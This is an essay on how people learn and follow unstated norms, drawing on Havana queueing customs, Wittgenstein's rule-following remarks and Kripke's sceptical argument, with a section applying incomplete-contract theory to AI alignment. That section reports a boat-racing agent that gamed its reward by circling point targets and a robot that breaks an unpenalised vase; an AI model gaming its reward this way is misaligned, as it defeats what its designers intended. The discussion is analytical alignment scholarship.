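# Learning to Follow Norms from Social Practice without Explicit Rules

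## What it means to follow a norm nobody has stated

A norm is a standard by which a group treats behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, whether or not anyone has stated it. Some norms are explicit rules, stated in words or code, such as a speed limit or a restaurant's dress code, but most are not. People learn how close to stand to a stranger, or how long to wait before reminding a friend about a loan, by watching others, joining in, and occasionally being corrected. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers have debated, mostly in response to Ludwig Wittgenstein, how such learning can settle what to do in a case the learner has never encountered, and whether it depends on a natural inclination to go on as other people do. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face a practical version of this problem, because they want machines to behave acceptably in situations for which nobody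 wrote an instruction.

Queueing is a convenient example because almost everyone does it without having read the rules. Fagundes (2018), in *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line*, describes a surprisingly complex set of unwritten rules and exceptions that keeps queues stable without help from the law. The rules also vary. In Havana, people often queue without standing in a line. Someone arriving at a shop calls out "¿El último?" to find the last person, and then asks whom that person is behind, so that the order survives if somebody leaves. According to The Tico Times' *In an online world, Cuba remains a stand-in-line society* (2015), the new arrival has to stay until the next person arrives and asks the same question, and can then wait in the shade or join another queue.

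In *Waiting in Lines in Cuba Causes Conflicts*, Fernandez describes watching foreigners misread the line at a Havana money exchange on two successive days. They lined up behind the few people standing at the door, while several of those who were next sat elsewhere in the square.

A newcomer like this can learn only from examples. The reporter in The Tico Times was queueing for cheese when a man in work clothes, with a little boy, walked up to the counter, apologised to the line and asked to buy one small piece. Everybody let him. The child, the size of the purchase, the hurry or the apology could each explain why, but these explanations differ on whether the next person who tries it should be let through. Watching for longer helps (pregnant women and the elderly go to the front too), but any finite set of examples still fits many different rules. Philosophers call this underdetermination,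 and Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on it with "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition on every sum a person has so far worked out. Experience from home does not settle which rule applies either. *Cutting in Line*, a paper in management science, notes that some bank customers push ahead with an excuse about urgency, and that people in other queues aggressively ban the same behaviour.

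An essay on AI agents and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that when a group's norms are entirely implicit, they can be learned only by observation. The observer looks for what people reliably do without punishment, and for tempting things that they avoid or that others punish. Evidence of punishment will be thin wherever a norm works well, since few people break it in front of the newcomer. Often the newcomer has to break the norm herself to see how others react. A student's account published by UNC-Chapel Hill describes confused and irritated looks in a Cuban queue before a kind man explained the system. His explanation briefly made the norm an explicit rule, but a visitor who is told how to join and when one may leave still has to work out the exceptions.

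### Regularities, matching and following

At midday, people waiting in a hot square drift towards the shade. This is a regularity, a pattern in what people do, and nobody thinks a man who stays in the sun has done something wrong. People do object to queue-jumping. The Psychologist reports surveys of U2 fans, including 206 in Atlanta, who said that a queue-jumper would upset them equally whether he pushed in ahead of them or behind them. An intruder behind doesn't lengthen a fan's wait, so the anger seems to concern a wrong as well as a loss. This evidence is limited to what fans said in surveys, and the researchers suspected a practical motive too, because any threat to the established order might end in chaos.

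Suppose a tourist reaches the money exchange when nobody else is waiting, sits on a bench because her feet hurt, and walks in when the door opens. She has matched the rule of the Havana queue, meaning that she behaved as it requires, for whatever reason. A local arrives later, asks who is last in line, watches the woman ahead of him, and gets up when she goes in. If he had mistaken someone else for her and got up too early, he would have seen this as his own error and sat down again. He is following the rule, meaning that he behaves as it requires because he is guided by it, so he can also get it wrong.

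Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*, explains why following a rule and matching it are different. A person can follow a rule and still fail to match it, because she does not notice that it applies or because she makes a mistake in carrying it out. She can also match a rule without following it, since any stretch of behaviour matches infinitely many rules. The tourist on the bench, for example, also matched "whoever sits nearest the door goes first". Boghossian also warns that we can fairly judge a person by a rule she was not following, which is especially relevant to newcomers. His example is Peter, who throws a charity envelope in the bin unopened and is open to criticism even though he has no policy about envelopes. Similarly, the Havana norm applied to the foreigners at the money exchange while they followed the one they had brought from home.

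Philosophers disagree about how much is involved in being guided by a rule. On one natural view, a person accepts a rule, sees that the circumstances call for it, and infers what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Boghossian's difficulty with this view: inference itself involves following a rule, so applying any rule would require first applying another. Broome (2012) replies that following a rule means acting on a suitably complex disposition, where a disposition is what a person or system would do in given circumstances, including ones that never arise. The dispute matters for unstated norms because, if guidance required a formula to consult, hardly anyone could follow a norm that nobody had formulated. That seems wrong about people who have queued in Havana all their lives.

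### What makes a move correct, and how people come to make it

A pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and then 12. What makes 12 the correct continuation? That it accords with the rule she is following, "add 2", whereas 13 would not; and then one has to say what made "add 2" her rule, which is the hard part. How did she come to write 12? Perhaps a teacher drilled her, or perhaps she copied it from the next desk. People often run these questions together, though an answer to one need not help with the other. A full history of the pupil's schooling could leave it open why 12 is right, and a proof that 12 is right would reveal nothing about her schooling. (Wittgenstein's pupil, who continues a series in a way that astonishes his teacher, makes trouble on both counts.)

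How a newcomer learns an unstated norm and what makes her moves right or wrong are different questions, but they are easy to confuse because the answer to both seems to be what other people do. She learns from the group's reactions, and on many accounts those reactions also make her moves right or wrong. But on a morning when foreigners outnumber Cubans outside the money exchange, most of the people in view are queueing incorrectly by the local standard, and a visitor who learns from the majority learns the wrong thing. One of the Cubans whom Fernandez met worried that more foreigners would take the line at the door for the real one, and that there would then be two queues. If that went on for long enough, the norm itself might change, so the two questions are connected.

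### Three things an inclination to conform can mean

The idea that following a rule depends on an inclination to conform is ambiguous, and this ambiguity causes much of the disagreement about it.

Following an unstated norm can mean sharing natural reactions, where similar learners tend to continue from the same examples in the same way without copying one another. Imagine two strangers in separate rooms. An experimenter shows each of them three round pebbles and asks for another "like these" from a mixed tray. Nobody pressures or corrects them, and both pick a round one, though a flat one of the same weight would also have fitted. Neither would think the other mistaken for choosing by weight instead.

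Conformity in the narrower sense is the tendency to move towards what others do because they do it. The psychologist Solomon Asch produced it by asking people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of his confederates had all given the same answer. The confederates answered wrongly on 12 trials. According to Thomas Edison State University's *Conformity and Obedience*, 76 per cent of participants went along with them at least once, and participants conformed on a third of those trials. They did so against their natural reaction, which was to choose the matching line, and although the confederates were not correcting anybody. Some participants may have begun to doubt their own eyes, so the clearest example of conformity is a participant who still saw which line matched but named another.

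Answerability to correction means treating other people's corrections as bearing on whether one was right. Fernandez comes close to a pure example. She had joined the visible line, so she did not share the local way of going on, and copying the people nearest to her would have kept her where she was. When a Cuban told her that her place was behind a lady sitting by an obelisk, she accepted this. Another Cuban then corrected some Australians who had lined up behind her, and Fernandez tried to interpret. The Australians asked what the big deal was and said that anyone who was supposed to go ahead of them could do so. If they had kept to that, they would have matched the rule, with everyone served in the proper order, but they did not see that they had got anything wrong.

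Philosophers build on different members of this trio. On Hannah Ginsborg's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person takes her own way of going on to be appropriate without first grasping a rule that makes it so, and the norms are natural. This is close to shared natural reactions. For Robert Brandom, the norms are social and arise from people holding one another to commitments, which is closer to answerability. Neither view gives much support to the idea that rule-following rests on conformity. In the example of the square, a learner with strong conformity and no answerability would have joined the longer line, whichever it was.

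### Some vocabulary from machine learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers, usually in small steps, so that the model's outputs on a set of examples come closer to a target. Generalisation is how the trained model handles inputs that were not among the examples. Examples alone never determine this, for the same reason that one sale of cheese does not determine the rule about exceptions. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its examples equally well. The bias can come from the model's design, the training procedure or earlier training. People have inductive biases too. In these terms, shared natural reactions are the effect of biases that many people have in common, and a machine need not have the same biases.

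In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. The designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a value to each combination of situation and action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets that earned points, and it never finished the race.

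A language model learns to predict how a text continues, one word or word fragment at a time. Developers first train it at length on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually for much less time, to shape how it responds to users. Fine-tuning uses selected examples or reinforcement learning from ratings of the model's answers.

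### Why a written list always leaves gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, use the theory of contracts to argue that we cannot spare machines the newcomer's predicament by writing all the norms down. A principal who hires an agent would ideally write a complete contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that such contracts are routinely impossible. The parties cannot imagine every contingency, drafting costs money, and some things that matter cannot be described clearly or verified by a court. Even an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a third party fill it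 when they know more. A reward function is a contract of this kind, and designers leave it incomplete for much the same reasons.

Their main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learned its route when the room was empty, and now there is a vase in the way. Since the reward function doesn't penalize breaking vases, the robot drives straight into it. A human worker whose contract pays per box and also doesn't mention vases will walk around it. She reads an implied term into the contract, based on courts, customs and other people's disapproval.

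Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the case to explain why adding the vase to the list wouldn't be enough. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients themselves might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Norms depend so much on place and circumstance that they think building in a particular community's norms is as hopeless as writing the complete contract. A machine instead needs the human worker's ability to read and predict how the community will respond, whatever its norms are.

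This is a strong argument against a list fixed in advance, but it does not establish that a machine that learns from social practice will do better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution must draw on norms from outside the reward function. A designer might also accept the gaps and have the machine stop and ask, much as contracting parties leave some matters to settle later. The machine would then have to recognise when to ask, because a robot that stopped at every object missing from its specification would get little work done.

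Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about breakages, so the vase may no longer be the hard part, but the structure of the problem remains. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to these models. A complete contract would need to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output, and there are far too many possible outputs to go through. Agents that act in the world also face too many possibilities to list. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute considers an AI agent that is given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million on a retail website. The agent would have to judge which symbols are fit to put on a product, how to address customers, and whether it may raise prices in a shortage.

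Norms differ from place to place. The Darden School of Business' *Waiting in Line Around the World* observes that customers in some countries expect to mill about and jockey for attention, while in others the same scene could permanently harm a brand. Norms also change over time; Americans once did not have to wear seatbelts. And according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the norms that are supposed to fill the gaps also have gaps, which courts and communities close only as cases come up. Even a perfect record of a society's norms on a given day would therefore leave some questions open.

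The essay calls for normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. A sanction here is any response by others that penalises a behaviour, from a frown to exclusion. A machine could have this ability and still break a norm whenever the gain outweighed the sanction. The essay also invokes a much more demanding standard, Adam Smith's moral person, who tries to avoid deserving blame even where nobody would blame him.

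## Wittgenstein on training, custom and agreement

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks how anybody gets from the words of a rule to the next step. He uses the order "add 2" as an example. It doesn't seem to leave anything out, unlike the reward function that omitted vases and so led the robot to break one. The book consists of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imagined objector whose words are in quotation marks, so Wittgenstein doesn't accept every sentence in it. Remarks 185 to 242 deal with following a rule, and they are difficult enough that Baker and Hacker (2009) give them a whole volume of commentary in *Wittgenstein*.

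### The pupil who writes 1004

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has been taught to write out the natural numbers, and then other series in response to orders such as "+1" and "+2". All his exercises and tests have stayed below 1000. When his teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past that point, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She says that he should have added two and tells him to look at how he began, but he doesn't see what is wrong. He may also protest that he did go on in the same way. Repeating the old examples would be useless, since he thinks they support him. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000.

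The pupil wants to know whether he got it right, so he takes the teacher's correction seriously. But "look how you began" can help him only if he sees the beginning as she does. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking in the direction from fingertip to wrist. If a host pointed to the door, a guest like this would look back towards the host. A second gesture to show him which way to look wouldn't help, because he would follow that one backwards too. Pointing works between people who already tend to follow it in the same direction. The teacher had been relying on shared natural reactions like this since the first lesson, and had no reason to notice until the pupil reached 1000.

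The teacher can't settle the matter by saying what she meant. She probably didn't think of 1002 when she gave the order, and even if she did, she didn't also think of every other step, such as writing 1868 after 1866 or 100036 after 100034. She may reply that she meant the pupil to write the next number but one after every number he wrote, and that all the steps follow from this. But she and the pupil disagree about exactly what follows from it at 1000. Wittgenstein doesn't deny that she knew he should write 1002. He takes this to mean that she would have answered "1002" if asked at the time, and he compares it to a man's confidence that he would have jumped in after someone who fell into the water. He rejects only the idea that, in meaning the order, her mind flew ahead and took every step in advance.

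Wittgenstein says that the question of whether the formula determines the steps contains a mistake, and he looks at how we ordinarily talk about formulas and steps. Some people have been taught in such a way that they all get the same value of y from y = x² for the same x. For people with this sort of training, he says, the order "+3" completely determines every step. Other people might not know what to do with the order, or might respond with complete certainty but each in a different way. Similarly, he says, we talk as if a machine already contained all its future movements, and forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt.

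### Why interpretations run out

The objector in §198 asks how a rule can teach him what to do at a given point, when whatever he does fits the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein wants to restrict the word "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another. The teacher does this when she explains "add 2" as "write the next number but one". The pupil could accept her explanation and say that after 1000 the next number but one is 1004. If she adds that he must skip exactly one number each time, he could agree to that too and still apply it in his own way.

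Suppose that a rule could guide people only through an interpretation. The interpretation is itself an expression of the rule, so it would need a further interpretation, and so on, and nobody would ever act. Wittgenstein says that every interpretation "hangs in the air together with what it interprets". In §201 he states the result as a paradox, which Kripke makes the basis of his sceptical argument. If every course of action can be made to accord with a rule, every course can also be made to conflict with it, so there is neither accord nor conflict. The man who got up too early outside the money exchange in Havana would not have made a mistake, because some reading of the local norm would have allowed getting up when he did.

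Wittgenstein calls this a misunderstanding. Each interpretation satisfies us for a moment, until we think of another behind it. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, which people show from case to case in what we call following the rule and going against it. This argument assumes that people do follow rules, which a determined sceptic would dispute. It also leaves room for interpretation in ordinary life. Somebody who sees a man in a hurry, with a child, go to the front of the cheese queue may wonder whether the child or the hurry excused him. But Wittgenstein says in §213 that even if someone could have doubted in certain circumstances, it doesn't follow that anyone did.

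If Wittgenstein's regress argument is right, putting a norm into words can clear up particular doubts, but people still have to apply the words, and at some point they do so without further words. On this view, unstated norms are not simply a vaguer, less secure version of explicit rules.

### Training, custom and bedrock

Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with a walker's turning left. He first suggests that other people have trained her to react to the sign in a particular way, and now she does. An objector complains that this gives only a cause, which explains how she came to go by signposts but not what going by a signpost consists in. Wittgenstein answers that he has given more than a cause, because a person can go by a signpost only if there is a custom of regularly using signposts. If a fallen branch happened to point left and she happened to turn left at it, she would not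 be going by the branch as she goes by a sign.

In §199 Wittgenstein adds that there could not have been only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule. He thinks that following a rule is a custom, like making a report, giving an order or playing chess. He grants that someone can now invent a game that nobody ever plays, but asks whether this would have been possible if mankind had never played any games. In §202 he makes the remark that has caused the most trouble, that following a rule is a practice and that thinking one is following a rule is not following it. He concludes that nobody can follow a rule "privately", because thinking one was following it would then be the same as following it.

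Wittgenstein considers how to teach a practice in the hard case where the learner doesn't yet have the concepts "same" and "regular", so the teacher can't use them in her explanations. She shows him things of the same colour, length and shape, has him find and make others, and has him continue ornamental patterns. He copies what she does, and she influences him by showing agreement, rejection, expectation or encouragement. Sometimes she lets him go his own way, and sometimes she holds him back. The teaching isn't circular, because she never explains a word by means of itself.

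The objector suspects that the teacher keeps the essential thing to herself and leaves the learner to guess it from her examples. Wittgenstein replies that she gives the learner every explanation she could give herself. If the learner were guessing, several interpretations would occur to him and he would pick one, but then he could ask her which was right. On this view, the teacher has no fuller rule in her head for the learner to infer from the examples. She too learned to go on from examples and exercises, and her ability extends beyond them in the same way as his will.

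Someone asked why they continue a pattern as they do can give reasons for a while. "My reasons will soon give out", Wittgenstein writes in §211, and then he acts without reasons. In §217 he compares this to digging. Once he has exhausted the justifications, he has reached bedrock and his spade is turned, and he is inclined to say that this is simply what he does. He also writes that he follows the rule blindly, by which he means that he doesn't choose between alternatives. A bookkeeper can follow a rule blindly in this sense while adding up a column with great care, and still have no answer for someone who asks why 1002 comes after 1000 when adding 2.

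But acting confidently and without reasons is not enough to count as following a rule. In §237 Wittgenstein describes a man who guides one point of a pair of compasses along a line while the other point draws a second line. He keeps altering the opening of the compasses, apparently with great precision, and watches the first line all the time as if it determined what he did. Onlookers can find no regularity in what he does and can't learn from him how to do it. They might say that the line seems to intimate to him how he has to go, but that it isn't a rule. So someone who has reached bedrock must still be doing something regular, and it seems to matter too that other people can learn it.

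### What people agree in

In §206 Wittgenstein asks who is right if two people react differently to the same order and training. He doesn't answer directly, but imagines an explorer in an unknown country trying to work out whether the people there give orders, obey them or rebel against them. He says that shared human behaviour ("the common behaviour of mankind" in an older translation) is the system of reference by which we interpret an unknown language. The explorer can recognise an order because she knows what people tend to do when somebody gives one. In a second case, the people's activities seem intelligible, and gagging one of them throws his actions into confusion, but there is no regular connection between the sounds they make and what they do. Wittgenstein says there isn't enough regularity here to call it language.

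Regularity of this kind is so familiar that people rarely notice it. Mathematicians don't come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule. In §241 Wittgenstein rejects the objector's seemingly obvious conclusion that human agreement decides what is true and what is false. He answers that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. This is agreement in "form of life", not in opinions.

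He explains the difference by way of measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from obtaining and stating results, but what we call measuring depends partly on a certain constancy in the results. Suppose two carpenters measure a table and both get 180 centimetres. Their agreement doesn't make it that long, and they might both have misread the tape. But if everybody who measured a table got a different figure each time, and checking didn't help, we would no longer call it measuring. *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules* (Malcolm, 1989) quotes an arithmetical version from Wittgenstein's lectures. People multiply numbers with a thousand digits, and their results differ after a certain point, even after checking. Asked what the right result would be, Wittgenstein says that this "has ceased to be a calculation". People need to agree widely for a question to have a right answer,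 but their agreement doesn't settle which answer is right.

People agree in their use of colour words without conforming to one another. Each person applies the word on her own, usually without hesitating. As Malcolm points out with Wittgenstein's own example, nobody finds out whether an object is red by asking a crowd and taking the most common answer. Deference could not fully explain the agreement, because someone would have to apply the word first without deferring to anyone. The participants in Asch's experiment who named the wrong line agreed with the confederates in the sense that Wittgenstein sets aside in §241.

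A queue differs from a table because its order depends on what people do. If everyone in Havana came to queue differently, the norm would have changed without anyone discovering an error. §241 of the *Philosophical Investigations* is about what is true and false, and reading it as a theory of social norms would stretch its meaning.

It is unclear how much an interpretation of Wittgenstein can rely on the phrase "form of life". Malcolm takes it to mean the characteristic behaviour of a species, a tribe or a society, and gives the daily exchange of greetings as an example. Hacker (2015) points out in *Forms of Life* that Wittgenstein uses the phrase only three times in the *Philosophical Investigations*, and denies that it is a pivotal concept there. He sees it as a minor sign of a larger change in Wittgenstein's approach, from treating language as a kind of calculus to studying it as an anthropologist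 would.

### Whether a practice needs more than one person

The agreement in these remarks is agreement between people. Malcolm thinks it follows that somebody who had never met another person couldn't follow a rule, and he attributes this view to Wittgenstein. Baker and Hacker (1990), in *Malcolm on Language and Rules*, reply that agreement in judgements and definitions is necessary for a shared language, but that someone could still have a language if nobody else shared their use of signs. On their view, other people must be able to learn a practice, even if nobody else has actually learned it.

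The two sides disagree about whether someone who has been alone since birth could follow a rule. Both accept that a person raised among others can follow rules while alone, as Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe does with the English and arithmetic he learned before reaching the island. Neither side thinks that people consult a majority before they act.

Baker and Hacker hold that a rule is internally related to the acts that accord with it, so anyone who doesn't write 1002 after 1000 is not following "+2", whatever other people write. They infer that majority behaviour can't be the criterion of correctness, and that "the rule and nothing but the rule" determines what is correct. Malcolm accepts the internal relation but denies that it settles which steps accord with the rule. In his view, a rule doesn't come with its applications. People have to produce them, and people with similar training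 and equal intelligence could produce different ones. He says that if drivers at a busy London intersection didn't agree about which way to turn at a sign, the signs might as well be taken down. The example is evidence against the idea that a rule settles everything by itself, but it is weaker evidence about a solitary person, because drivers need to agree partly to avoid collisions.

Malcolm also cites a passage from Wittgenstein's other writings in which one chimpanzee scratches a figure in the earth and another scratches a row of similar figures. Whatever was going on in their minds, the first has not given a rule and the second is not following one. Things would be different if we had also observed instruction, imitation, failed attempts, reward and punishment, and if the trained animal could then continue figures it had never seen. Malcolm infers that someone who has always lived alone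 lacks the circumstances in which anyone gives, enforces or follows a rule. But the example describes one set of circumstances that would be enough for rule-following, and doesn't exclude others.

Wittgenstein imagines a caveman who draws a regular pattern on the wall of his cave. He says that the caveman isn't acting according to a rule merely because we can state one that fits, and that a thrush that keeps repeating a phrase doesn't give itself a rule either. Regular behaviour is therefore not enough for following a rule. Yet in the same passage he allows that the caveman can give himself a rule, and suggests that it is a rule because it is analogous to what we call a rule in human dealings. This leaves open how close the analogy has to be. Elsewhere he wonders whether asking if a solitary person could follow a rule is like asking if a solitary person could carry on a trade, but he doesn't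 answer. Malcolm thinks that the questions are alike, and that both possibilities are absurd. Baker and Hacker think the questions are clearly not alike.

In §243 Wittgenstein imagines people who speak only in monologue, and says that an explorer who watched and listened to them might manage to translate their language. Baker and Hacker count this in their favour. Malcolm answers that Wittgenstein doesn't describe these people's past, and that they could be monks who grew up normally and then joined an order that forbids its members to talk to one another. This is possible, but the example can't settle the question for either side. The 2009 edition of Baker and Hacker includes a new essay on Crusoe, which Hacker wrote to end the dispute about what Wittgenstein meant "once and for all". That dispute is separate from whether someone who has always lived alone could in fact follow a rule.

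A man who has lived alone on an island since infancy might cut a notch in a post every evening, with a long notch after every six short ones. One evening he cuts a long notch after only five. He checks the row, fills the cut with mud, and makes a short one. On Baker and Hacker's view, this could be a case of following a rule, because the activity recurs and an explorer who landed on the island could learn it and see where he went wrong. On Malcolm's view, the man has only cut a notch and filled it in. Nothing independent of his own behaviour makes the repair correct, so the distinction in §202 between following a rule and thinking that one is following it does not apply to him.

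Malcolm's worry is more pressing if the islander's practice changes slowly. In *Man as the Measure*, Pears asks whether a Crusoe who talked to himself might let his use of words slip without noticing. The islander might come to cut his long notch after seven short ones, convinced that he had always done so. The old notches on the post would show that he was wrong, but he has no such record of how he used to use a word. Other people make such a slip easier to catch, but a whole village could also drift without noticing. If Malcolm says that the village's custom has then changed, the islander can say the same about his own. A villager does have the advantage that, at any given time, she can be wrong by a standard that other people maintain. The islander can compare what he does now only with his own past and future conduct. It isn't obvious that this is too little, since he did find the misplaced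 notch and change it.

Baker and Hacker's requirement that others could learn the practice also implies that some possible learner could come to go on as the practitioner does, even if he has never met anyone. The explorer sees the islander's finite row of notches, which fits many rules. She would naturally continue it by marking every seventh evening, so she concludes that this is his rule. But if he resembled Wittgenstein's pupil, he might switch to every fourteenth evening after a thousand notches and feel that he was doing the same as before. To learn what he was doing, she would have to come to find that continuation natural, or find words for it that they both took in the same way.

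## Kripke's sceptical argument and the role of the community

If the explorer and the islander came to share a language, she could ask him about his notches. He might answer that he had meant "every seventh evening" from the start, and she would probably believe him. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke describes a sceptic who wouldn't. According to the sceptic, nothing in the islander's behaviour or mind ever made it true that he meant this rule rather than another that fits the same notches, so there is no fact for his answer to be right about. The sceptic says the same about people who grew up in a village, and about every word they use.

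Kripke presents the sceptical argument as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and doesn't endorse it. Philosophers often attribute it to an imaginary author called Kripkenstein.

### The sum 68 + 57

Imagine a woman who has done many additions, all of them with numbers below 57. (For someone with more experience, the sceptic can choose a larger number, since everybody has done only finitely many sums.) She now works out 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. The sceptic tells her that, if she wants to use "plus" as she used it in the past, she should answer 5. He suggests that she used to mean quus by it, a function that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes out in this way:

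x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He asks whether she meant addition when she used "plus" in the past. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant quus wild and has no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, some fact about her past must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

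The sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and lets her cite anything about her behaviour and her mind, including things nobody else could observe. If she still can't find a fact that settles what she meant by "plus", he concludes that there isn't one. He starts with what she meant in the past only because they need words to have the conversation, so he lets her assume that she means plus by "plus" today. She has to drop this assumption if no fact settled what she meant in the past, because then none settles what she means now either.

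Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that Hannah Ginsborg takes the sceptic to be asking how the woman knows that 125 is the right way to go on from her earlier answers. Ginsborg replies that the woman can know this without knowing what she meant by those answers. Alexander Miller defends the usual reading, on which the questions about knowledge are only a dramatic device.

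The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Someone who sees a table at the foot of the Eiffel Tower for the first time will call it a table, but by "table" she may always have meant "tabair", Kripke's word for something that is either a chair at the foot of the Eiffel Tower or a table anywhere else. The same doubt applies to unstated norms. A man who has let pregnant women go ahead of him in every queue so far may have been following a rule that makes an exception for the cheese counter, where he has not yet queued.

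The sceptic demands the fact that made it true that the woman meant plus, and this fact must also show why she ought to answer 125. Suppose a neuroscientist found a pattern in her brain that reliably leads her to say "125". The pattern would explain her answer, but a similar one could lead somebody else to a wrong answer, so it wouldn't yet show that hers was right.

Most philosophers accept that whatever gives a word its meaning has to settle which uses of it are correct. They disagree about how much more the second demand involves. Daniel Whiting thinks that a word's meaning obliges people not to misapply it, though other considerations can override this obligation. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that meaning creates obligations of its own. On a weaker reading of the demand, the woman only needs some basis for her answer, so that it is more than a guess.

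### Facts that might settle what she meant

Kripke's sceptic considers at least ten candidates, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. Her past answers can't settle what she meant, because quus fits them all. She may object that she learned addition as a method rather than from a list of answers. She counted out x marbles, counted out y more, pushed the heaps together and counted them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it came from joining two heaps of which at least one had 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. Any instruction she adds to explain "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way, which is Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations again.

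Meaning quus also seems more complicated than meaning plus. Kripke answers that simplicity can help someone choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact they are about, and the sceptic denies that there is. Besides, the woman seems to just know what she means, without comparing explanations of her own past behaviour.

David Lewis argued in 1983 that instances of adding are really more alike than instances of quadding, and that this makes addition a more eligible thing to mean. On this view, simplicity helps to make it true that she meant plus, so Kripke's first objection no longer applies. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian sees no obvious kind of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. James Shaw (2023) defends a version that uses only everyday ideas of regularity. He thinks she meant addition because it is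 the most regular and uniform way to continue the clearly good answers she has given. Shaw offers this as an answer to the first demand only. It also seems to depend on people finding the same continuations regular, but Wittgenstein's pupil thought that writing 1004 was going on in the same way.

Even if meaning plus feels a certain way and she can recognise the feeling, it is hard to see how she could use it to decide whether to answer 125 or 5. Kripke asks us to imagine that she has a special kind of headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign. The headache wouldn't help her choose between the two answers. A mental picture has the same problem, since she would still have to apply it to the new sum.

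The philosopher Gottlob Frege held that meanings are abstract objects, which many people can grasp. If a speaker had grasped the one for addition, it would determine the answer to every sum. The sceptic can grant that such objects exist and still ask what in her finite mind connected her with this one rather than the one for quaddition. She could instead point to a calculator that does what she meant. But calculators break down, and we can't say which outputs of a calculator (or of a trained network) are faults unless we know what somebody meant it to compute.

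She may finally say that meaning plus is a state of its own kind, which nobody can explain in other terms. Kripke admits that this may be impossible to refute, but he calls it desperate. He finds it mysterious how a finite state could contain the answers to infinitely many sums, and how she could be aware of it. Wright (1984), quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who intends to prosecute anybody who trespasses on his land. This intention applies to endlessly many situations, and ordinarily nobody finds that strange. The sceptic has the same doubts about intentions as about meanings, so the example doesn't refute him, but it shows how much we would have to give up if he were right. Wright accepts that he still has to explain how people know what they mean without inferring it.

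### Dispositions

On the dispositional view, meaning plus consists in being disposed to give the sums of numbers, including numbers one has never come across. Nobody had ever asked the woman for 68 + 57, but she would have said 125 if somebody had. She had this disposition without being asked, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The view attracts philosophers who want to explain meaning in scientific terms.

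Kripke first objects that her dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore define a new function that agrees with addition for all the numbers she could handle and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. A defender may reply that she would give the sum if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke answers that we have no idea what she would do then, and that she might go insane or start to behave as if she meant quus. The defender could stipulate that she would also carry out her intention to add, but that assumes she meant addition, which the sceptic asked him to establish.

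Simon Blackburn replied that a glass can have a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian pointed out that we can imagine the same glass there, with the same physical make-up, but to imagine the woman adding the inaccessible numbers, we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to become world champion.

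Jared Warren's 2020 answer doesn't need the giant brain. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains it with the sum 1,091 + 2,906. Most people don't know the answer immediately, but they can add 1 to 6, then 9 to 0, and so on until they reach 3,997. If the two numbers were enormously long, the woman would never finish, but she is disposed to carry out the step for each pair of digits. Warren says that these linked dispositions still make up a composite disposition to give the sum.

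Kripke's second objection is that people make mistakes. Suppose that a man regularly forgets to carry, and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. But we would like to say that he means plus and got it wrong. Norms raise the same difficulty. The local who got up too early outside the money exchange in Havana was disposed to get up at that moment, yet he was making a mistake by the rule he was following.

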